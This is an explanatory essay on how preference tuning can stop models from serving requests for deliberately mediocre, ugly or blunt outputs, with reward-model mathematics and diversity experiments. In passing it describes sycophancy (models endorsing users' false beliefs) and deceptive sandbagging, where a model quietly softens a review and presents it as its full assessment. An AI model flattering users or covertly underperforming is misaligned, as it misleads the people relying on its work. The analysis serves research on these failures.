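# Serving requests for deliberately plain, unflattering or unpleasant outputs

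## What these requests are and why raters' preferences work against them

Developers of AI models that write text or make pictures usually finish by training them on people's judgements. Raters compare outputs, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This usually serves users well, because most want clear answers and attractive pictures, but some have good reasons to want the opposite. A deliberately unappealing output is one that does what the user asked for but that most raters would mark down if they didn't know the request.

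A teacher who trains exam markers, for instance, asks for a C-grade essay. The markers need to see where the grade boundary falls, so the essay should have a drifting thesis, evidence that does not quite support its point and some clumsy sentences. A B-plus essay with two spelling mistakes added would teach them the wrong boundary. A satirist asks for an ugly, badly lit portrait of an imaginary tycoon, because the joke depends on the contrast between how the man sees himself and how he looks in the picture. A novelist asks for a blunt review of a manuscript and will use it to decide whether to send the book to agents now or spend another year on it. The manager of a block of flats asks for a plainly written notice that the water will be off on Tuesday from nine until noon, since people will read it on their way to the lift.

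Of the four requesters, only the teacher wants poor work. Flatness suits a notice, and an unsparing review may take more skill than a kind one. But a rater who saw any of these outputs without the request, next to a warmer or more attractive rival, would probably choose the rival. It therefore helps to divide a rating into two parts. General appeal is the part of the score that an output would earn regardless of the request. Request match is how far the output has the properties the requester asked for, including the unattractive ones. The two tend to rise together for ordinary requests, but for these four a closer match does not bring more general appeal.

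### How preference tuning works

A language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to assign a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. The equivalent model for images has learned only to reproduce them. A base model has learned from terrible essays as well as excellent ones and can continue either kind. But it is awkward to use because it may continue the text of a request instead of answering it.

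In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts, attach a target answer to each, and train the model to make that answer more probable. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that if nothing limits the fit, the model gives the target answer to each training prompt with probability one. So if every target answer is polished, the model learns to write polished answers before raters compare any outputs, and a later failure to write plainly may come partly from this stage.

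A rater, who may be a person or another AI model, sees a prompt with two outputs and picks the better one. Developers then use these choices to train a separate model, called the reward model, to score the chosen output in each pair higher. Usually, the gap between two scores represents the odds that a rater would pick one output over the other. Equal scores mean even odds, and a wide gap means a rater would almost certainly pick the higher-scoring output.

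The reward model can now stand in for the raters, which makes reinforcement learning possible. The language model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the high scorers. Without some restraint this would push the language model toward any quirk in the scoring, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the base model. It is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Dierking and colleagues write the goal, averaged over the training prompts, as

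$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y the output, r the reward model's score, π the model in training and β the optimisation strength. A larger β weakens the pull back to the base model, and as β grows, even small gaps in score become large gaps in how often each output appears. In practice, the pull is often towards the model after supervised fine-tuning rather than the raw base model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but fits the language model directly to the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. All such training is commonly called preference tuning.

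This formula allows for ugly pictures, because the score depends on the prompt as well as the output. A rater who reads the teacher's request and picks the convincingly mediocre essay helps train the reward model to score mediocrity highly in that context. But if such prompts are rare in the training data, or if hurried raters pick the nicer output anyway, the reward model learns general appeal and little about whether an output matches the request. Tuning then pushes every output toward that general appeal. How far this happens in real systems is an empirical question.

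In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Tülu 3 models, prints two of their answers to a question about what that method is. The version trained with supervised fine-tuning alone answered in four paragraphs of continuous prose. The version that had also gone through DPO covered similar ground at nearly twice the length, with numbered points, bold labels and separate lists of applications and challenges, even though this form of DPO includes a control on length. Lambert's explanation is that developers train models to match the average preferences of many raters, and that people who judge quickly often find a longer answer more thorough or trustworthy. This is a single pair of answers, and raters' tastes vary more than it might suggest. Lambert also attributes the Llama 3 models' high scores in a public ranking based on users' votes to answers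 that were more succinct and clever than their rivals'. Lambert considers style part of what makes information useful, and so sees tuning that improves it as valuable rather than damaging.

### Defaults and steerability

The question in Lambert's example contained no instruction about style, so it bears on default behaviour, which is what a model does when the prompt does not say which kind of output the user wants. Steerability is how reliably the model produces a specified kind of output when told to. Dierking and colleagues insist on separating the two, because a model can strongly favour one kind of output by default and still produce the opposite kind whenever the user asks for it. In their example, an assistant may recommend a recipe with meat or dairy to a stranger, as long as it switches once it learns that the user is vegan. They have opinions and cultural values in mind, but the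 distinction also applies fairly easily to prose and pictures.

A pleasing default is fine as long as users can override it. When someone types only "portrait of a man", the model has to choose the lighting, and it is sensible to choose the flattering light that most people who leave the matter open would like. A satirist who types "ugly, hard flash, bad skin" and gets the same light has a real complaint, because the model didn't follow the prompt.

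Much of the research on how tuning narrows models measures only their defaults, as Dierking and colleagues point out. A finding that tuned models write in a more polished or more uniform way when nobody has asked for anything else does not establish that they cannot write a C-grade essay. Steerability also comes in degrees. If the novelist gets an honest verdict only at the fifth attempt, after threats and capital letters, the model can still produce one, but it has become harder to steer. Most users will see little practical difference between that and a model that cannot produce one at all.

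### Four causes of failure

If the satirist does get a handsome portrait, preference tuning is only one of at least four possible causes, and they call for different remedies.

Tuning may have made attractive faces so probable that the model produces them despite the instruction. If so, the same model before tuning should follow the request better, and stronger tuning should make the failure worse.

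Safety training is another possible cause. Developers also train models to decline or tone down harmful material, and a cruel likeness or a hateful villain can resemble such material. If safety training is the cause, failures should depend on the subject of the request rather than its style, and they should not occur with the notice about the water, which is harmless. Open refusals are easy to recognise, but a model may also produce a milder version without comment, which looks just like the result of a tuned preference for pleasantness.

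Lack of skill is another explanation, and often a plausible one. Writing a believable C-grade essay requires knowing what C-grade students get wrong, which is different from knowing how to write badly. A model that lacks the skill should fail both before and after tuning, and should also struggle with equally demanding requests for attractive outputs.

Finally, the prompt may be unclear. "Mediocre" means little without a marking scheme, and "be brutal" might mean "leave out the padding" or "exaggerate for effect". More exact wording should fix this. In a commercial product, the user may also see only part of the prompt, because the company that built the product can add its own instructions, such as to be cheerful.

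These causes can overlap, so the tests don't separate them cleanly. Dierking and colleagues distinguish a "can't" failure from a "won't" failure by showing the model two answers and asking which one fits the requested perspective. If the model can pick the right answer but doesn't give it when told to, it has a "won't" failure. The same test could use two essays and ask which deserves the C. But a "can't" result would not rule out tuning as the cause, because tuning can reduce the model's ability to recognise what the user asked for, as it did in their experiments. And a "won't" result doesn't show whether a learned preference for polish or a safety rule is responsible. Only a comparison with the same model before tuning, on requests that raise no safety question, comes close to isolating the effect of raters' preferences.

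### What developers say their models should do

The two most detailed public rulebooks suggest that softening answers is not company policy. If it were, a softened answer would hardly count as a failure of training.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its GPT models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach" (quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Instructions rank by source, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) gives the order as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override root rules in any conversation, and developers are the people who build applications on the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI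 Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged: users can explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines are weak defaults that context alone can displace. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed rules on style. According to KIberblick's German report *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the published change log says that style should now depend more on what users prefer. The model should therefore follow a request for flat prose unless the application's developer has fixed a different tone.

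Mowshowitz quotes a passage relevant to flattery in which OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI also warns there against the opposite error, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants and acts on that. Both warnings apply to the novelist. A model should not praise the manuscript in order to please, or conclude that a person who asked for a hard verdict secretly needs encouragement. It may raise a concern, but the user decides. However, OpenAI also wants the model to check when it expects that a person might not endorse a request on reflection. That is reasonable for an angry email, but it would be a nuisance for a satirist who has to confirm three times that the portrait should be ugly. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

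Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on 21 January 2026 and used to train its Claude models. It sets a standard of honesty under which a user who asks for blunt criticism is asking for something close to what Claude should give anyway. Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and should not tell even white lies or give deliberately vague answers to placate someone. Tact remains welcome, so the default review will probably be gentler than the novelist wants. But users and operators (Anthropic's word for businesses that build on Claude) can switch some behaviours on, and Anthropic generally holds requested behaviour to a lower standard than behaviour Claude volunteers. *Claude's Constitution* also lists as faults watering a task down without telling the user why, and condescending to users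 about their ability to handle information.

A user may want a review harsher than the manuscript deserves, perhaps to rehearse for hostile critics. The constitution also allows this, because its honesty rules cover only sincere assertions. They don't cover statements that both sides know are not Claude's own view, such as a persuasive essay or a role the user has asked it to play. Both sides do have to know, though, and a user who says only "be harsh" may take the exaggeration for a real assessment.

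A mediocre draft written on request differs from what AI researchers call sandbagging, or secret underperformance, because it creates no false impression. Askell and colleagues define deceptive sandbagging as deliberately giving a lower-quality response "while implying that this is the best it can do". The teacher's C-grade essay is deliberately worse, but it doesn't imply that, since the teacher asked for a C and knows what a C is. The softened review, if anything, comes closer to sandbagging. If a model deliberately held back its criticisms and presented the result as its full assessment, the novelist would get less than the model could give and would not know it. If the softening is only a habit left over from tuning, it isn't deliberate, but the novelist is no better off.

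Both companies set limits. OpenAI requires its models to respect firm safety boundaries and consider foreseeable consequences, whatever the user says. Anthropic does not want Claude to write highly discriminatory jokes, make defamatory claims about real people, or play a controversial figure in a way that could be hurtful and embarrass the company. It recognises the value of fiction about crime or abuse but notes that some people use creative work as a shield. It also counts refusing to engage with clearly fictional material as a fault. The satirist's imaginary tycoon is therefore a safer subject than a living politician, and Anthropic leaves the hateful villain to judgement. These limits hardly affect the essay, the notice or the review of an ordinary manuscript.

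The rules describe how the companies intend their models to behave. KIberblick reports OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Askell and colleagues write that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution's ideals. When one of these models adds a cheerful opening to the notice about the water, it does something that neither company's published rules call for.

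## Theory: how rewarding average approval can remove what one person asked for

The training goal given above has an exact solution, which shows how a reward model's mild preference for handsome pictures could leave a tuned model that almost never produces an ugly one. The solution also shows that tuning has this effect only if the reward model has misjudged the request.

### The odds formula

The rule that turns a gap in scores into odds is usually the Bradley–Terry model of choice. With r(x, y) as the score of output y to prompt x, the chance that a rater picks output a over output b is

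$$P(a\succ b\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}$$

With a gap of 0.5, about 62% of raters pick a, and with a gap of 1.4 about 80% do.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the solution to the training goal as

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

In words, tuning multiplies the base probability of each output by exp(β × reward) and then divides by Z(x), the total over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one. That total is the same for every output, so it cancels when one output's probability is divided by another's:

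$$\frac{\pi_\beta(a\mid x)}{\pi_\beta(b\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b\mid x)}\;e^{\beta\Delta},\qquad \Delta=r(x,a)-r(x,b)$$

So a reward gap of Δ multiplies the odds between two outputs by exp(βΔ).

Suppose the base model can produce only two pictures from the satirist's prompt, one ugly and one handsome, and produces the ugly one 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that the reward model scores the handsome one 0.5 higher. At β = 2, the odds for the ugly picture fall from 4 to 4 × e⁻¹, or about 1.5, and it still appears about 60% of the time. The two pictures are equally likely at a β of about 2.8. At β = 10, the odds fall to 4 × e⁻⁵, or about 0.027, so the ugly picture appears less than 3% of the time and the satirist would need nearly forty attempts, on average, to get it.

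A β of 10 is at the low end of the usual range, which Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put at the equivalent of 10 to 100 in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that if the base model gives every output some chance, the tuned optimum does too, so the ugly picture never disappears altogether. But at β = 100 it would turn up in this example about once in a billion trillion attempts.

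Developers can also produce this effect without further training, by generating several outputs and returning the one with the highest score. If every handsome picture outscores every ugly one, by however small a margin, the satirist gets an ugly picture only when all the candidates are ugly. That happens 41% of the time with four candidates (0.8⁴) and less than 3% of the time with sixteen.

### Request match against general appeal

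The example assumed that the handsome picture scores higher. Whether it does depends on how the reward model weighs request match against general appeal. As a simple model, let the reward be a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y)=w_M\,M(x,y)+w_A\,A(y)$$

M is request match and A is general appeal. If the ugly picture leads by ΔM on match and the handsome one leads by ΔA on appeal, the handsome picture gets the higher reward when

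$$w_A\,\Delta A>w_M\,\Delta M$$

If the ugly picture the requester asked for leads by 1 on match, the handsome one leads by 2 on appeal, and match has a weight of 1, the handsome picture scores higher overall once the weight on appeal passes 0.5. A weight of 0.75 gives the handsome picture the lead of 0.5 used above, while a weight of 0.25 gives the ugly one the same lead. Starting from the same base odds of 4 to 1, the ugly picture's share changes as follows.

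| β | Appeal weight 0.75 (handsome picture scores higher) | Appeal weight 0.25 (ugly picture scores higher) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 71% | 87% |
| 2 | 60% | 92% |
| 5 | 25% | 98% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 99.8% |

Strong tuning therefore does harm only when the reward undervalues the picture's match to the request or can't detect it. If the reward model scored that match correctly, it would favour the ugly picture, and stronger tuning would serve the satirist better. Stronger tuning magnifies the effect of even a small fault in the reward. At β = 1 the two reward models in the table lead to rather similar products, but at β = 10 one product almost always gives the satirist the ugly picture and the other almost never does.

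Real reward models need not add two separate parts like this. A rater may admire an ugly portrait because it is so well composed, and the ugliness then contributes to both match and appeal. The sum still helps show what kind of fault would have to be present.

### Where the fault can come from

One likely source is a shortage of relevant prompts. If one comparison in a thousand involves a request for something unattractive, a reward model that gets all of those wrong loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, which developers who track overall accuracy would hardly notice.

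A related problem may affect how large the gaps between scores are. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* documents that reward models trained on rankings can end up with the same spread of scores for every prompt. The gaps are then as wide for a prompt with many acceptable answers as for a prompt with one right answer. The request can still affect the order of the outputs, but tuning would favor higher-scoring outputs as strongly on matters of taste as on matters of fact.

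Raters may also read the same request differently. Suppose that 62 out of 100 judge the satirist's two pictures by looks alone and the other 38 check them against the prompt. Even if every rater is certain, the pooled choices give the handsome picture the same lead of 0.5, and at β = 10 the output almost never reflects the view of the 38. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites earlier work showing that pooling raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average position. The resulting ranking need not match the standard that any one rater applied.

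Filtering out disagreement can make this worse. If developers drop raters who often differ from the majority, they may drop the people who read the prompt. The developers of HPSv3, a reward model for images, filtered their annotators. There are good reasons to filter, though. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagree 37% of the time in one widely used dataset, and note that much of this is probably random error, which favouring the majority helps to remove. But careless raters and careful raters in the minority look alike in the data.

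A single score may not be able to represent even unfiltered choices. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, a reward model can represent people's preferences only if they contain no Condorcet cycle, in which one majority prefers a to b, another prefers b to c, and a third prefers c to a. Raters who prioritize match, polish and brevity differently could produce such a cycle over three versions of the notice about the water. Any reward model would then get at least one of those majority preferences wrong.

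The best-measured source of fault is raters' liking for familiar text, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call typicality bias. They draw on psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust what is easy to read. They model the reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)+\varepsilon(x)$$

Here r_true is the output's actual usefulness, ε is a noise term, and the base model's log-probability measures how typical the text is. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, by checking whether the more typical answer was also rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of being rated more helpful. Equally correct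 answers can still differ in other qualities, such as clarity, so part of this effect may be a preference for better writing that is also more probable.

Putting this reward into the solution for tuning gives

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha\beta}\;e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}$$

The exponent on the base probabilities is greater than one, so common outputs become more common and rare ones rarer. With α = 0.57 and β = 10, the exponent is 6.7, so base odds of 2 to 1 between two equally useful answers become about 100 to 1. That figure is only illustrative, because the estimate of α uses the average log-probability per token (a word or part of one), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

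Typical outputs also need not be attractive. The base probability in the formula depends on the prompt, so a base model given "ugly, hard flash, bad skin" should assign a higher probability to an ugly portrait than to a handsome one. A plain notice about a water shut-off is also very typical text. Typicality bias alone might therefore help those two requesters. It is more of a risk for the teacher, because real C-grade essays contain odd errors and clumsy phrases that are individually improbable. The bias would push towards a stock mediocre essay with stock mistakes. It could harm more requests if raters favour what is familiar in general rather than what is typical for the request, but the formula doesn't cover that case.

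### What the formal results prove

Slocum and colleagues prove the simplest result. Suppose a share p of raters prefer one of two outputs, the Bradley–Terry model describes their choices, the reward model fits those choices exactly, and training reaches its optimum. The tuned probability of that output is then proportional to its base probability times p^β. If the base model is equally likely to produce either output and 80% of raters prefer one, a model tuned at β = 10 produces the preferred output 99.9999% of the time. If only 55% prefer it, the tuned model produces it about 88% of the time.

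The result concerns groups who want different answers to the same prompt, so it applies most directly to default behaviour. If one person in five prefers plain prose and nobody specifies a style, plain prose almost disappears. When the prompt does ask for plain prose, p becomes the share of raters who would choose it given that request. If most raters follow the request, p is large and, under the same formula, plain prose survives. The proposition implies a loss of steerability only when most raters, or the reward model standing in for them, rate other styles above the one requested.

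GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the training objective causes diversity collapse, a fall in the variety of a model's outputs after tuning. Better algorithms, more data and unlimited computing power would therefore not prevent it, they argue. With a reward gap of 0.1 and a common setting equivalent to β = 1,000, the optimal model is more than 10⁴³ times as likely to produce the higher-scoring of two outputs that were equally likely before tuning. They also tested their formula for the point at which reward overtakes base probability, using a toy problem with two good outputs. The base model gave a much higher probability to the one with the lower reward. The formula predicted that the tuned model would switch to the other at a β of about 7.6, and it switched between 6.7 and 10.

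They show that if two outputs earn the same reward, tuning leaves the odds between them unchanged at any β. So a reward model that gave full marks to both the teacher's C-grade essay and the polished one would not strengthen a habit of polish from supervised fine-tuning, but it would not undo it either. To undo it, the reward has to be higher for the C-grade essay.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show that even a perfect reward model does not make the outputs match people's preferences, assuming that the model can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the best one. The mismatch arises because the penalty carries over the starting model's leanings. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the tuned model virtually disregards a minority preference. Suppose supervised fine-tuning has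 left odds of 99 to 1 against the ugly picture, and a sound reward model favours it by 0.5. At β = 2, the tuning is too weak to help the satirist much, and the picture's share rises from 1% to just under 3%. Reaching 60% takes a β of 10.

Xiao and colleagues found such lopsided odds in practice when they sampled pairs of answers from two small language models and compared the probabilities within each pair. One answer often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that some of this imbalance comes from length rather than content, because a longer answer's probability is the product of more word probabilities and so tends to be lower.

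Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, as do Xiao and colleagues, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to maximising average reward and treats the penalty as only opposing it. The second account fits the loss of the ugly picture better. As Xiao and colleagues show, training without any penalty would put all the probability on the highest-scoring output, even if raters had split 51 to 49. The penalty softens this effect, but not enough at the usual settings. The penalty is to blame when the starting model has bad habits, because it preserves them.

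Skobelev and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning, unlike preference tuning, has no built-in tendency towards collapse, and that with enough examples a model's variety approaches that of the data. In their tests on survey answers, three of four models at first repeated themselves more than the human respondents did, but all four came close to the human level after enough training. A developer could therefore correct a tendency to over-polish learned in supervised fine-tuning by adding C-grade essays to the examples, but collecting more choices from the same raters would not remove the distortion from preference tuning.

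### The case of flattery

Shapira and colleagues analyze whole classes of output rather than single pairs. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief, but their main theorem holds for any measurable feature of an output, such as "handsomer than requested" or "gentler than requested". Tuning makes a feature more common exactly when the feature is positively correlated with exp(βr) across the base model's outputs. When tuning is weak, this means the feature becomes more common if outputs that have it score higher on average than outputs that lack it.

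Under strong tuning, a few extreme scores can reverse the outcome, and a developer who checked only average scores would not expect it. Suppose every ugly picture scores 1, while 99% of handsome ones score 0 and the remaining 1% score 2. Ugly pictures then score higher on average, as the satirist asked. If the base odds are 4 to 1 in favour of ugly pictures, their share rises to 95% at β = 2. At β = 10 it falls below 2%, because tuning this strong favours the rare handsome pictures with the top score.

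The effect is also larger when the base model spreads its probability across several kinds of output. If it already gives nearly all its probability to one kind, moderate differences in reward change little. This may protect requests that the base model handles very reliably.

Shapira and colleagues trace the bias back to the raters by averaging the log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, a positive average means the reward model will favour agreement. The average can still be negative when most raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs, because a few pairs in which raters overwhelmingly reject it can outweigh many narrow wins.

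To test existing reward models, they then added a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions and generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers from a language model and kept the top scorer, agreement with the mistake rose on those prompts and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it concerns factual errors. A softened review of a novel involves no false statement by the user, and reward models could favor softened reviews on a larger or smaller share of prompts.

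Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that flattery gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake in it. Requests for deliberately unappealing outputs, however, seem likely to be served better when the requester does the rating, because the satirist knows the picture was meant to be ugly and an independent rater may not. If both guesses are right, using independent raters would reduce flattery but make ugly pictures harder to get.

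### What the formulas leave out

All these results describe the exact optimum of a simplified problem. Real developers work with a limited number of ratings, a network that cannot represent every set of probabilities, and training that stops early. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that such approximations may change the predicted effect. Commercial training also mixes many goals and may include requests for bad prose or ugly pictures.

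The gap of 0.5 in the example is an assumption. Only measurements on real reward models can show how large the gap is for such requests, or even whether it is positive or negative. A published β isn't enough either, because only the product of β and the reward enters the formula, so doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β.

The formula also implies that it is hard to tell from a finished model why it rarely produces the ugly picture. If the base odds are 4 to 1 in favour of that picture, the reward is faulty and β = 10, its final share is 2.6%. If the base odds are 99 to 1 against it, the reward is sound and β = 2, its final share is 2.7%. A satirist could not tell the two models apart, yet preference tuning caused the low share in the first case and slightly raised it in the second. The poor starting odds in the second case might come from supervised fine-tuning or from a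 lack of skill.

Finally, the formula treats each prompt separately, so raters' preferences among answers to "portrait of a man" don't affect the optimum for "ugly portrait of a man". But in a real network both prompts use the same parameters, so training on one can change the answer to the other. When Dierking and colleagues rewarded one side of a cultural disagreement on prompts that left the choice open, their models also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to. The odds formula can't be used to predict this effect or its size.

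## Training experiments: what models lose as tuning proceeds

A finished model gives few clues about why it rarely produces the ugly picture a user asks for. Experiments that compare a model with its earlier versions, or that tune a model while changing one thing at a time, provide better evidence. They measured how varied a model's outputs are, whether it can still take a side that training did not favour, and how accurate its answers are after a change of tone. None of them tested ugly portraits or C-grade essays, so applying the results to the satirist and the teacher requires inference, which is much stronger for some results than for others.

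### When variety falls

Tuned models usually produce less varied outputs than their base models, and preference tuning is an obvious possible cause. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras traced this loss of variety through 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy) after each stage of training. The versions share a base model but follow three routes. The Think route starts with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked answers from two other AI models. The Instruct route uses about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both then use DPO, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The RL-Zero route applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

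Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 outputs for each prompt in 15 tasks, from summaries and mathematics to stories, and measured how far apart the outputs were in meaning. The changes below are averaged over the tasks and given as shares of the base model's variety.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
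| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

On both full routes, most of the loss came during supervised fine-tuning, before the models were trained on comparisons between outputs. DPO removed a good deal more on the Instruct route, where more variety remained. The developers began the Instruct route from the Think model after its supervised fine-tuning, so the 38% is the loss that remained after broader data had restored part of the variety.

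*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites contrasting work by Liu, in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it, until 40% to 79% of the questions in one test set drew answers that all meant the same thing. Karouzos and colleagues would attribute the difference in results to the training data. A model trained on answers from two similar teacher models learns a narrow range of answers, which leaves little variety for DPO to remove. If they are right, a model's polish may come as much from the example answers its developers chose as from raters' preferences.

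The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety, but they offer little guidance for a remedy. On story prompts they kept all of it, but an LLM judge (a language model that compares outputs in place of a human rater) preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The finished Think and Instruct models won more than 97% of these comparisons, but their 16 stories per prompt amounted to only about 2.6 distinct ones, against 6.9 for the base model. The wording of the Think model's stories became more varied during tuning even though the stories themselves became more alike.

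RL-Zero also doesn't fit the theory well. Its developers used no penalty for moving away from the base model, which in principle allows outputs to become extremely concentrated, yet the models kept their variety. Training may have stopped well short of the optimum, or the variety may have survived because a pass-or-fail reward gives every passing output the same score.

A fall in variety isn't necessarily a loss. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on only the correct outputs for six tasks with checkable answers. On one programming test, less than 10% of the fall remained, so most of it came from the model making fewer mistakes. On a test of whether outputs obey stated format rules, 83% remained, so the model's range had narrowed even among outputs that followed the instructions. Most users would welcome fewer mistakes, but the teacher needs plausible ones for a believable C-grade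 essay, and a model that no longer makes them unprompted must be able to make them on purpose.

### Variety among good outputs

Defenders of tuning usually argue that variety is worthless without quality. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama models at different stages of tuning 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts, and counted variety only to the extent that the outputs were good. Programs had to run without errors, and two programs counted as different only if they produced different results on the same inputs. By this measure, preference-tuned models were more varied than base models or models with supervised fine-tuning alone. But among the programs that worked, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the supervised ones did, and they scored higher overall because many more of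 their programs ran.

The result for stories depends even more on how variety is scored. An LLM judge rated the quality of each story from 0 to 1 and the similarity of each pair. The variety score multiplied a pair's two quality marks by the difference between the stories. Without the quality marks, stories from preference-tuned models were much more alike than those from supervised models, but with them the preference-tuned stories scored higher on variety. The quality weighting can easily cause this reversal. If the quality of both stories rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the product of their marks rises from 0.25 to 0.81, so the pair can lose two thirds of its difference and still score higher.

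This measure suits someone who wants ten good ideas for a story, but it is no use to the teacher, because a judge who marks for general quality will give a C-grade essay a low mark however well it fits the request. A model could lose the ability to write such essays with almost no effect on its score. However, many of the base model's extra outputs were broken programs or incoherent stories, so its variety is not a ready supply of mediocre essays. A marker learns nothing about the C boundary from an essay that makes no sense.

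Tuning does not always leave a model with too little variety. Skobelev and colleagues compared programs from four small instruction-tuned models with human solutions to the same problems. The average similarity among a model's programs ranged from 26% below the human level to 64% above it, and further fine-tuning on human solutions brought models on both sides closer to the human level. The human solutions had all passed the problem's tests, so some of the models' extra variety may have come from faulty programs, but the result still counts against a general rule that tuned models are more uniform than people.

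### From low variety to a failed request

Tuning may also replace other qualities with pleasantness. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked the Llama 3.1 base model and two tuned versions of it for four-line poems on coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. People made 720 pairwise comparisons of the poems, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate tasks. A base-model poem was judged most original on all four topics but most pleasant on none. Overall preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08).

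This result would be expected if raters reward general appeal and tuning trains models to produce it. The test is small, with five poems per model on each topic, and the base model won one of the four comparisons for overall preference. It also covers only default behaviour, since West and Potts asked for a poem about coffee without asking for it to be sour or ugly.

Another of West and Potts's tests comes closer to measuring steerability, because the prompt specified the desired result. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10, with every number equally likely, and collected 1,500 answers. Tuned versions strongly favoured 7, and their answers were roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base model's, or more. Among the tuned versions, the one with only supervised fine-tuning came closest to an even spread. Any single 7 is a valid answer, so the failure appears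 only over many attempts. The satirist's request is different because it calls for only one ugly portrait, which need not be representative.

When asked for ten numbers at once, all the tuned models came far closer to an even spread, and three of the four larger ones came closer than the base model. They did this partly by avoiding repeats, as people do when they try to look random, so the sequences were not truly random. But the models could clearly still produce the other numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a prompting method that uses this ability, in which the user asks for five jokes with a probability for each, then draws one from the list. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that tuned models gave one answer over and over when asked for a random draw, and did so more at each stage of training, although they could describe the correct distribution.

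Low variety by default is therefore weak evidence that a model can't produce plain or unpleasant outputs when asked. But it matters to anyone who needs many different examples. A teacher who wants thirty C-grade essays for training markers may get the same essay thirty times, with the same wandering thesis and misused quotation, even if the model follows the instruction each time. To find out whether tuning also makes a model worse at following the instruction, researchers need to measure both default outputs and responses to instructions in the same model as training proceeds.

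### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues did this in October 2026, using cultural values instead of style. They took 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers at opposite ends of one of six dimensions. One dimension runs from collectivism to individualism. Another concerns comfort with uncertainty and includes a question about whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model to choose the answers at one end and another copy to choose the opposite answers, making twelve runs. They kept back 1,536 questions for testing, including all those about work and family, so that some test topics were new to the models.

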